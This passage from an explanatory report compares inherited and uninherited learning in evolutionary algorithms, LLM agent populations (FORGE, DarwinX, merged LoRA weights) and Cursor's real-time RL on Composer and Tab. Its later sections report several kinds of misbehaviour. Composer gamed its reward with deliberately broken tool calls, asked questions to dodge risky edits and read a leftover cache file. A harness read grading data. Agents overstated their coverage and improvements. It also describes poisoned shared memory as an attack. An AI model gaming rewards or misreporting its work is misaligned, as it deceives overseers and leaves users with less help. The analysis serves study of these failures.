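The ranking of the mechanisms is reversed, and search would make things even worse. If the environment stayed the same for a hundred generations at a time, inherited learning would again perform far better.

### Inheriting the lesson or learning it afresh

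Lo and Zhao's comparison does not include a population that learns without passing on what it learns. In their model, such a lineage with L at 0.2 would start every generation at 0.5 and reach 0.56 through learning. The adapted lineage would keep an advantage of 0.128 and would need about 36 generations to catch up from a 1% share, compared with 24 if nobody learned. Learning that is not inherited therefore slows selection in this model but does not stop it.

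Experiments with simulated animals and robots have compared learning that offspring inherit with learning that they don't. These studies call learning without inheritance "Darwinian", a word that Lo and Zhao use for no learning at all. In *Evolving Learnable Neural Networks under Changing Environments* (Sasaki and Tokoro, 1999), neural networks learned to tell food from poison, and the researchers varied how much of each network's learning its offspring inherited. When the environment kept changing, populations that inherited less learning behaved more stably and adapted better, and those that inherited no learning did best. But *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments* (2024) reports that robots that inherited learned traits did better than robots that didn't across six environments, particularly in difficult ones.

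The type of environmental change may explain the difference. *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen, 2026) classifies changing environments by whether they require conflicting behaviour and by how well a robot can anticipate the next environment. The same way of walking may still work when rough ground changes shape. But if the goal switches between two directions every generation, a robot that inherits its parent's habits sets off the wrong way unless it can sense where the goal is.

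Inherited learning can also fail when the environment never changes. Whitley, Gordon and Mathias (1994), in *Lamarckian evolution, the Baldwin effect and function optimization*, found problems on which plain evolution and Lamarckian evolution both got stuck at the same inferior solution, while a population that learned but did not pass on what it learned found the best one. Their mathematical analysis covered only four-digit strings in an infinite population, with learning limited to a single improving step. On a different problem, Lamarckian evolution and learning without inheritance were equally effective, according to a study by Gruau and Whitley cited in *Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect in Evolutionary Neural Networks*.

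Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr (2026), in *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect*, show why this happens on a problem that they could analyse at any size. A solution is a string of n digits, each 0 or 1, divided into blocks of length k. The score rises as blocks become all 1s from left to right. In the first unfinished block, however, a solution scores more for having fewer 1s, so evolution drifts towards all 0s, the opposite of what it needs. Learning is a *local search*, which changes one digit at a time as long as the score improves. With blocks of four, the unfinished block contributes:

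| Number of 1s in the block | Score without learning | Score after local search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 or more |
| 4 | 4 or more | 4 or more |

In this case, learning helps a population escape 0000 more when offspring don't inherit what was learned. Without learning, a solution stuck at 0000 has to change all four digits at once, because every step in between scores worse. With Lamarckian inheritance, it has to change three at once. If it changes only two, local search turns them back to 0 and the offspring inherits 0000 again. When learning affects only the score, the offspring keeps its two 1s and scores as well as its parent. The population can then drift among zero, one and two 1s until it eventually reaches three, and learning changes the last 0 to a 1.

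Benito and colleagues prove that, for a single parent that produces one offspring at a time, the number of rounds grows in proportion to n^(k+1) without learning, n^k with Lamarckian inheritance and n² with learning that offspring don't inherit. For 100 digits (n) and blocks of four (k), ignoring constant factors, that is ten billion, a hundred million and ten thousand rounds.

Each round of learning takes computation, though, and this can change the ranking. If every step of local search needs n evaluations of the score, total computation is proportional to n⁴ for uninherited learning and n^(k+1) for the other two methods. Uninherited learning then needs the most computation for blocks of two, ties with the others for blocks of three and needs the least for longer blocks. It has to repeat much of the same learning in every generation, whereas a Lamarckian solution starts close to where its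 parent finished.

The difference was smaller in their tests on networks of linked points. One task was to find the largest group of points with no links between them, and the other was to split the points into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. Each method could evaluate 40,000 solutions. The table gives the average results for one type of large random network.

| Method | Largest unlinked group | Links between the two groups |
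|---|---|---|
| Evolution without learning | 30.7 | 23,549 |
| Lamarckian inheritance | 37.8 | 23,862 |
| Learning that is not inherited | 42.1 | 23,857 |
| Specialised solver | 45.6 | 23,884 |

Evolution with either kind of learning beat evolution alone on every type of network. Uninherited learning did better than inherited learning on most of the unlinked-group tests, and the two were practically equal on the splitting task. However, the limit of 40,000 does not count the work of local search, and uninherited learning took the most computing time. Local search was also a weak form of learning in the unlinked-group task, because it could remove points that broke the rule but not add any.

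Turney's *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* concludes that Lamarckian algorithms are not better for most problems in evolutionary computing. Lo and Zhao's model cannot produce this result because it represents behaviour as a single number, which learning always moves closer to the best value. There is no local optimum between 0.5 and 0.8, so inheriting a partly learned behaviour never leads a lineage away from a better one.

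## Agents that pass on memories and instructions

A language-model agent can write down what it has learned, and another agent can use the lesson without any training. A company with ten agents that process invoices could compare them once a month and give the best agent's correction file to the other nine. Bogdanov, Lung and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of arrangement in *FORGE* with agents that defend a simulated computer network.

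### How FORGE copies the leader's notes

FORGE alternates between learning and selection. In the inner loop, each agent plays 30-step episodes against an attacker called B-line. The agent sees only part of the network, and chance affects the outcome. After a failed episode, a reflection agent using the same language model reads the record and writes *rules* (advice in plain text), *examples* (demonstrations of what to do) or both. FORGE adds this text to the agent's prompt and never changes the model's weights. The loop follows an earlier method, Reflexion, in which an agent learns alone from written reflections on its failures.

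The outer loop runs between stages, when the program copies the best-performing agent's memory to the rest of the population. Once an agent has converged, it "graduates" and the program freezes it.

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the three forms of memory with each of four models, and FORGE did better than both baselines in all 12 combinations.

| Comparison | What FORGE adds | Improvement in average score |
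|---|---|---|
| Against agents without a memory | learning and copying | 1.7 to 7.7 times |
| Against Reflexion alone | copying and graduation | 29% to 72% |

A version without graduation kept the gains, so the gains come from copying, and graduation mainly saves computation. Scores in this task are penalties, so an improvement of 7.7 times presumably means that the average loss fell to about 13% of its former size. In the best case, the share of episodes with losses of more than 100 points fell to about 1%.

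Examples gave the best scores for three of the four models, while rules used about 40% less text. Models that started out worse gained more. These results come from one attacker in one simulated task, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider the comparison between model families only suggestive.

### Copying once or after every stage

Copying the leader can help only if some agents learn more than others. In Lo and Zhao's model, every learner closes the same share of the gap, so learners would gain nothing by copying one another. FORGE's agents can learn different amounts because they meet different failures and write different notes.

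In a constructed example, ten agents start with equally good notes. In each stage, the quality of an agent's notes rises by a common amount plus a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent's score is the quality of its notes plus luck, which also has a standard deviation of 1. After one stage, the highest score is on average 2.18 above the group's mean, but the notes of the agent that earned it are only 1.09 better than the mean. If all the other agents copy those notes, the group's average quality rises by 1.09, because they can't copy the leader's luck.

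| When the other nine copy the leader | Advantage over learning alone after five stages, if luck is 1 | If luck is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| Once, after the fifth stage | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| After every stage | 5.4 | 2.4 |

A company would also get the middle row's result by letting ten agents learn alone and keeping the best one. The Reflexion learners that FORGE is compared with never exchange notes, so part of the 29% to 72% may be achievable without repeated copying. Repeated copying helps much more when stages are long enough for the scores to reflect the notes rather than luck. Luck probably matters a lot in FORGE's task, where a few disastrous episodes can dominate an average.

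It is also surprising that notes written by the same model help this much. *SkillForge* (2026), which evolves written skills while it trains a model, uses a different model family to write them, citing Li and colleagues' finding that skills a model writes for itself bring little or no benefit, or even do harm, compared with skills from outside. FORGE may do better because it tests notes before it spreads them, but nobody has compared the two directly.

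### Selecting the software around a model

A successor can inherit a *harness* as well as notes. The harness is everything around the model that turns it into an agent, including prompts, tools, memory and control flow. In *DarwinX*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and let variants of Salesforce's harness compete.

In each round, a program picks a parent harness, and a model reads records of its runs and proposes an addition. The program then runs the child three times on each task in a subset. It considers the child for promotion if the child's gains exceed its losses and the losses stay within a small tolerance. For example, if the child's success rate rises from one in three to three in three on one task and falls from three in three to two in three on another, its net gain is one third, but it passes only if the tolerance is at least one third. The child must then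 pass a stricter test before it can guide further search. On the full suite, this test runs each of 89 tasks five times, for a total of 445 runs. The program also archives rejected variants, since one may solve a task that no other variant can, and it tries to merge variants with different strengths.

The main result is on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. With GPT-5.5 as the fixed model, the evolved harness solved 83.2% of them, compared with 75.5% for the original harness. The seven skills it gained all concern checking the work before handing it in. The evolved harness ran at a high effort setting and the original at the default, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched. The search also used the same 89 tasks as the final score. On a different test, where the final tasks were new, the evolved harness solved 28 of 41 and the original 25, a difference that could easily be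 chance.

Zhang, Dai and colleagues say they mean "natural selection" literally. But a model writes the edits after studying what went wrong, so they are not random mutations. The offspring inherit the edits, which makes this Lamarckian inheritance as much as selection.

### Merging and mutating weights

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, bred the models themselves. According to their March 2025 preprint, the population descends from ten specialists fine-tuned from one small model, Gemma 2 2B. Each specialist's genes are its *LoRA* weights, a compact set of adjustments to the original model.

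A child's weights are an average of its parents' weights, and the fitter parent counts for more. If one parent gets 60% of the questions right and the other 40%, the child receives 0.6 of the first parent's weights plus 0.4 of the second's. Mutation adds small random numbers to some of the weights. The best models survive automatically, and the program picks the other survivors at random, with probability proportional to their scores on 200 questions.

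In a step called *succession*, each model also carries an "experience vector" with one number for each of its weights. The program moves this vector towards those of the best models and away from that of the worst, then adds a fraction of it to the weights. The vector starts as random numbers and changes only through the scores of the population. Despite its name, it holds no record of the tasks a model has worked on, so no model in this system learns in use, and all improvement comes from selection and copying.

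The largest gain over the best starting model was 54.8%, on one of 12 test sets. In the preprint, the version with succession beat an earlier method, Model Swarms, by 10.75% on average, but it also combined the answers of several models, which may account for some of the difference. Selecting models on 200 questions is noisy too. If 40 models all had a true accuracy of 50% and made independent errors, the best would still score about 58% by luck. This luck does not inflate the reported gains, which were measured on separate test questions, but it still affects which models become parents.

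### Text that lasts without a score

All three systems measure performance and copy whatever scores well. *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026) describes a system without scoring. Three agents took turns with almost no instructions and no memory of earlier turns. They could send messages and edit a shared text store that kept decaying, so they had to maintain anything they wanted to keep.

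The agents developed ways to manage the store, divided up roles and agreed on protocols. They also invented worlds and myths, which grew more complex over time. This happened reliably across different combinations of models. *TerraLingua* (2026) likewise reports that culture accumulated in an artificial society when agents had persistent memory, limited resources and shared objects.

If notes disappear over time, that is enough to produce selection among them. If each note has a 5% chance of disappearing in any turn, a note that nobody copies has a 0.6% chance of lasting 100 turns. If agents copy a note, and each of its copies, in 6% of turns, there will be an average of 2.7 copies after 100 turns. Notes spread when something about them leads agents to copy them, whether or not they are true or useful, so a myth can spread as well as a filing rule. If a company let its invoice agents maintain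 a shared file without checking the agents' accuracy, the file could fill up with false or useless notes that agents tend to copy.

| | FORGE | DarwinX | Merged weights | Shared decaying text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of copying | an agent's written memory | the harness | LoRA weights | passages of text |
| What agents learn | rules and examples from failures | additions based on past runs | nothing in use | roles, protocols and stories |
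| What successors inherit | the leader's memory | the parent's harness, with the addition | a mixture of the parents' weights, and an experience vector | text that has not yet decayed |
| Tasks between selection events | one stage of 30-step episodes | a subset three times each, then up to 445 runs | 200 questions per model | no fixed number |
| If the model changes | each population kept one model | some gain on other models | the weights fit only their original model | different models could share a store |

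### When the model beneath the memory changes

Companies replace models every year or so, and a memory is more useful if it survives the switch. Merged LoRA weights don't survive it, because they adjust the weights of one particular model. A new model can at least read its predecessor's notes, but the FORGE results don't show whether it would benefit, since in each combination the same model wrote the notes and used them.

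The most direct evidence comes from *Forage V2* (unrelated to FORGE), in which teams of agents leave a notebook for the next team. It gave Claude Sonnet the knowledge that the stronger Claude Opus had gathered on a task about NVIDIA graphics processors.

| | Sonnet alone | Sonnet with Opus's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of what there was to find | 93.1% | 98.6% |
| Rounds needed | 7.0 | 4.5 |

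*GlossoGen* (2026) found something similar with language. Only sufficiently strong models could develop a shared language, but weaker models could then learn it. In both experiments, knowledge passed from a stronger model to a weaker one, but when a company upgrades its model, the stronger model inherits the weaker one's notes. It may not need them, and notes that work around a weakness it doesn't have could hold it back.

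The contents of the memory probably matter too. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), the gains from an evolved harness came from its tools, its long-term memory and the software connecting them, but not from its system prompt. The paper suggests that factual structure transfers while strategy written as prose does not. If so, a supplier's date format should transfer to a new model better than advice on handling difficult suppliers, and FORGE's rules may be among the less portable kinds of memory.

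DarwinX tested evolved harnesses on new models twice. On 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, the harness evolved with GPT-5.5 ran unchanged on Claude Opus 4.8 and solved 84.2%, compared with 80.8% for a strong reference harness, a difference of 17 problems. The paper cites measurements by Bjarnason and colleagues showing that repeated runs of the same agent on this benchmark can differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. On Terminal-Bench, an evolved harness scored 84.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 81.8% for OpenAI's own agent. Neither test ran the original Salesforce harness on the new model, so they don't show how much of the gain from evolution carried over.

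*Decision Context* (2026) tested its memory system on five more models, and agents using each one followed the remembered instructions 93% to 97% of the time. This shows that the method works with several models, which is a weaker result than showing that one model's memory works in another.

None of these experiments passes the same notes through several model releases in a row. Each time a company switches to a new model, it can test the notes by giving the model a sample of old tasks with and without them.

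The problem is harder when the model changes gradually. SkillForge trains the model and selects its written skills in the same run, so a skill's measured fitness depends on the weights at the time. A skill that helped an early version may be useless once training has built the same ability into the weights, a form of genetic assimilation. SkillForge therefore keeps updating the scores, retires weak skills and tests new ones.

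### When every agent copies the same leader

Copying the leader makes the population more alike. In FORGE, all agents that receive the leader's memory start the next stage with the same notes, so they can differ only through what they learn afterwards. Population-based training of neural networks also loses variety when selection is frequent. Bogdanov and colleagues' main results cover scores, failures and the amount of text, but not how similar the memories became.

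DarwinX offers a partial measurement. Four specialised variants of the harness solved 24, 25, 26 and 27 of 41 new tasks, each succeeding and failing on different tasks. A merged harness solved 28. The variant that did best on the training tasks did not do best on the new ones, so copying only the leader would have discarded useful abilities. During the search, the score on the training tasks rose from 50.5% to 100%, while the score on new tasks rose by 7.3 points. The training tasks changed as the search went on, so the two gains are not strictly comparable, but most of the improvement evidently did not carry over to new tasks.

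Variety isn't always necessary. When Zhang, Dai and colleagues evolved a harness for web browsing, the program rejected every merge, and all the gains came from a single lineage. The improvement, from 43.5% to 93.0%, was the largest in the study.

Copying can spread mistakes as well. Suppose that in each stage an agent has a 10% chance of writing a harmful rule that applies too rarely to affect its score. After five stages without copying, an average of 41% of agents have at least one such rule. If every agent copies the leader after each stage, there is a 41% chance that all of them have one and a 59% chance that none do. The average agent's risk is the same, but the failures now happen together, as they do for the fixed type in the fruit fly section. The company also loses a warning sign, because agents with the same bad rule no longer disagree with one another.

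An attacker can cause this kind of error deliberately. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) contrasts poisoned memory, which can persist without the attacker having access to training, with malicious text in a single prompt, whose effect is usually short-lived, and with poisoned weights, which require that access. An attacker who got a poisoned note into the leader's file would reach every agent at the next copy.

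Inherited faults can also be temporary, so comparing only the first and last versions can miss them. *SEAGym* (2026) ran saved versions of a harness, evolved with the method in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, on the same 80 training tasks. The final version was better overall than the first, but one version in between had lost abilities after changes to the harness.

Selection can remove bad habits if the test detects them. In the browsing experiment, the original harness often took forbidden shortcuts, such as reading the data used for grading. An audit of 1,260 tasks found 293 invalid runs before evolution and 17 afterwards, although new restrictions in the software may have contributed.

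An agent's own report is a poor substitute for such a test. In *Forage V2*, a single agent working without the system claimed complete coverage when it had found 15.9% of what there was to find. *Foundry*, which describes a system for coordinating large groups of agents, reports that agents without an outside evaluator claimed improvements that failed independent checks. The system therefore lets agents only propose additions to the shared memory, and a separate program checks each one before other agents can use it.

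## A coding model updated from its users every five hours

The previous section described research tests. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has trained models on its customers' behaviour and released the updated models to them within hours. It started with *Tab*, which predicts a programmer's next edit. In 2026 it described doing the same with *Composer*, an agent that edits files and runs commands to complete whole tasks.

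### Training on accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor's Tab model runs whenever a programmer types or moves the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. When it is confident enough, it shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. The post *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) describes how Cursor trained Tab on programmers' responses to these suggestions by *online reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for its behaviour while people are using it.

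In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the programmer would accept with probability p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so Tab does best by staying silent unless the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also takes account of the length of the suggestion and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

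Online reinforcement learning needs *on-policy* data, meaning records of the current model's behavior, so every update makes the existing records out of date. Suppose programmers accept 20% of the function names that Tab suggests. Each suggestion earns an average reward of −0.05, so Tab learns to suggest fewer. The updated model suggests names only when the code contains a clear hint, and programmers now accept 35% of them, which raises the average reward to +0.10. More training on the old records would still teach Tab to suggest fewer names, although its suggestions are now worth making.

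Cursor therefore gave each new checkpoint to users and collected fresh data before the next update. By its own figures, this took 1.5 to 2 hours, long enough for Tab to handle 25 to 33 million requests. Cursor also reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This means the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

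### One cycle of Composer

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described a similar loop for Composer in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026). One cycle takes about five hours.

| Step | What Cursor does | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Serve | Gives users the current checkpoint | Learning only in the context of each session |
| Collect | Records billions of tokens of users' interactions | None |
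| Score | Turns users' responses into rewards | None |
| Update | Adjusts all the weights | Inherited learning |
| Test | Runs the new checkpoint on its test suites | Selection |
| Deploy | Replaces the old checkpoint if the new one has no significant regressions | One generation gives way to the next |

Cursor hasn't published its reward formula. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says only that the company looks for signs that a user was happy or unhappy with a response. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two such signs, which Cursor uses to compare versions of the software around its models. One is the share of the agent's code that is still in the user's files after a fixed time. The other is a language model's judgment of whether the user was satisfied, based on their next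 message. For example, moving on to the next feature suggests satisfaction, while pasting in an error report suggests the opposite.

The weight update is Lamarckian inheritance, because the next checkpoint starts from weights that earlier users' responses have adjusted. The regression test is selection between only two versions, the new checkpoint and the old one. Jackson and colleagues don't mention training several candidates per cycle and keeping the best, as in Lo and Zhao's model of search. Cursor also runs A/B tests, which give users different versions at the same time and compare the results.

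Cursor's developers have also acted as selectors. According to AI Engineer, users liked the speed of early Composer prototypes but found them too weak for daily work. Cursor then judged checkpoints by whether its developers would choose to use them every day.

Learning and selection in this loop depend on different people. Under its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor trains only on data from users who have turned Privacy Mode off. The main regression suite, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). A change could therefore fail the test even though it suits customers, or pass because it suits the engineers.

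### Small gains, measured by the company

Jackson and colleagues report A/B results for Composer 1.5 among people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

The post doesn't give the number of users, the margins of error or the number of five-hour updates behind these changes, and no outside group appears to have tested them. If users normally keep 70% of edits, reliably detecting a 2.28% rise takes about 13,000 independent edits from each version. If one update brought only a tenth of that gain, detecting it would take about 1.3 million. Cursor may have enough users for that, but smaller developers would struggle to tell one checkpoint from the next.

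Better statistical methods can help a little. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) tested another coding agent, OpenHands, with over 15,000 users. Combining their ratings with ratings predicted by a model narrowed the margins of error by 40% compared with a standard A/B test, about as much as 2.8 times the data would.

The share of edits that users keep can also rise when an agent avoids difficult work. Suppose that 80 of 100 edits are easy and users keep 90% of them, while 20 are risky and users keep 40%, so users keep 80 in all. An agent that skipped four or five of the risky edits would raise the share by about 2.28% while giving users less useful code. Doing less would also reduce latency. The fall in dissatisfied follow-ups suggests a real improvement, since users who got less help would probably complain more. But if Cursor's reward includes these same measures, training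 should improve them, so they are weaker evidence that users benefit.

Outside tests exist only for named releases. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on a coding index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 and GPT-5.5 scored 65, each in its developer's own software. Composer's score reflects all of its training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the five-hour loop.

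Most of Composer's ability comes from earlier stages of training. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% on CursorBench, and Composer 2 scored 61.3% after further pretraining on code and reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. In simulation, a developer can have the model try the same task 16 or 128 times and reward the attempts that beat its average. A real user gives one response to one attempt, so a bad result could mean a poor attempt or a hard task, and Cursor therefore needs very large batches of user data. Each step of simulated training takes five to fifteen minutes, so a five-hour cycle is slow for training, though fast for a release. Cassano adds that a model must already be good before Cursor can train it on user feedback, because people won't use a bad one.

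### Whether lifetime and generation still differ

For Composer's checkpoints, a lifetime and a generation both last about five hours. Users' interactions with one checkpoint go into a single weight update, which produces its replacement. Since learning in the weights and replacement run at the same speed, a modeller can't treat either as finished while the other continues. Within a checkpoint's lifetime, learning happens only in context, during users' sessions.

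The two terms still differ for named releases. Techzine's *Cursor's advanced AI coding model has Chinese origins* reported the release of Composer 2 on 20 March 2026, and The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) dates the release of Composer 2.5 to 18 May. Cursor could have deployed at most about 280 checkpoints in those 59 days. If Composer 2 counts as one individual, these updates count as learning within its lifetime, and Composer 2.5 begins a new generation.

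Inheritance between named releases is less complete. Digital Magazin's *Cursor Composer 1.5* reports that version 1.5 kept the pretrained base of Composer 1. Composer 2 started from Kimi, so its weights did not descend from the ones that Composer 1.5's users had helped train. Cursor published the A/B gains about a week after Composer 2 came out. Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2, and it is unclear whether it kept anything Composer 2 learned from users. Cursor can still pass on its records, reward rules and tests.

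Longer tasks would separate the two terms again. Users currently respond within about an hour of an edit. If an agent worked alone for eight hours, Cursor would replace the checkpoint that started the task before the user saw the result, and the data would no longer be on-policy. Cassano said Cursor was shortening the cycle for now but would have to lengthen it as tasks grew longer.

### Two ways to score well without helping

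Training can teach a model to raise its reward without doing what the developer wanted, which is called *reward hacking*. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Composer's training on real users.

One problem involved tool calls, the commands with which Composer reads files or runs programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never earned a negative reward. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1, and Composer fails a task with probability q. An honest attempt earns 1 − 2q on average and a discarded example earns 0, so a broken call scores better whenever q is above one half. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, it never scores better on average than an honest attempt. Jackson and colleagues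 don't explain how they discovered the problem.

The other case involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer could not be penalised for code it did not write, so it learned to ask a question when an edit was risky. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the incentive to ask never reversed because of a flaw that Jackson and colleagues don't specify. Without a fix, Composer would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the editing rate.

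Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but it favours a suggestion once the chance of acceptance passes 25%. The question flaw could also have been hard to catch with some of Cursor's tests. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes one that checks that the model doesn't change code when the user only wanted an answer, and a model that edits too rarely would do well on it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to hide, because a simulated test gives a cheating model a higher score. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model cheated in simulated training by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file instead of working out the solution, and Cursor caught this with monitoring agents. But users' dissatisfaction corrects the model only if it affects the reward. Cursor's pipeline discarded it in the tool-call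 case, and in the other case Cursor's staff had to change the reward.

### How fast errors spread and how fast Cursor can fix them

Short cycles bring a model to a faulty target sooner, as in Lo and Zhao's result on wrong targets. If a faulty reward lowered Composer's editing rate by 1% in each cycle, the rate would be down about 5% after a day, 29% after a week and 76% after 30 days. An alarm set for a 10% fall would go off after 11 cycles, a little over two days.

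After staff repair the reward, a corrected checkpoint can reach users in about five hours. The damage may take longer to undo, since a model that recovers at the same pace would need another two days. Going back to an earlier checkpoint is quicker but loses whatever else the model has learned since.

Gradual losses can also pass the regression test. Suppose the suite has 500 tasks and Composer solves 60% of them. The measured difference between two checkpoints then varies by about three percentage points by chance. If each checkpoint is 0.2 points worse than the last, comparing it with its predecessor will rarely reveal the loss, but the model loses almost five points in 24 checkpoints, or five days. Also testing each checkpoint against a fixed older version would reveal the decline.

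The data can also change from one cycle to the next, because each batch comes mainly from people who were working during those hours. If programmers in Asia and Europe have different habits, each checkpoint partly learns from one group and then serves the other, as in the alternating environment where inherited learning was always out of date. Jackson and colleagues don't discuss this effect, which large batches and small updates would reduce.

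A model with frozen weights cannot drift in this way. Its faults are present at release, so the developer can look for them beforehand and users can learn to work around them. But the developer usually can't repair the weights until the next release, which may be months away, and until then can change only the instructions and software around the model. Frozen weights work well when testing can find the faults before release, while frequent updates help with faults that appear only in use, provided someone is watching for them.

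### Later changes and other developers

It is unclear whether Cursor's five-hour loop still runs. The company's announcement of Composer 2.5 describes simulated tasks and written feedback on specific mistakes, but not training on production use. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, about a model released in August 2026 with SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, doesn't mention training on production use either. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor two days later, and Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026) reports that the two companies' product and model teams have merged. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the editor became Grok Build on 30 November.

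It is also unclear how many other developers update models this often. Jain wrote in September 2025 that most trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label data, and released new models every few months. This is a competitor's description, but the release dates earlier in this report fit it. Those dates cover only named versions, and a developer could change the weights behind a name without announcing it. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which runs Composer for Cursor during reinforcement learning, said that companies with their own product should train models on it. His firm helps customers with such training, so his view is not evidence that many companies already do it.
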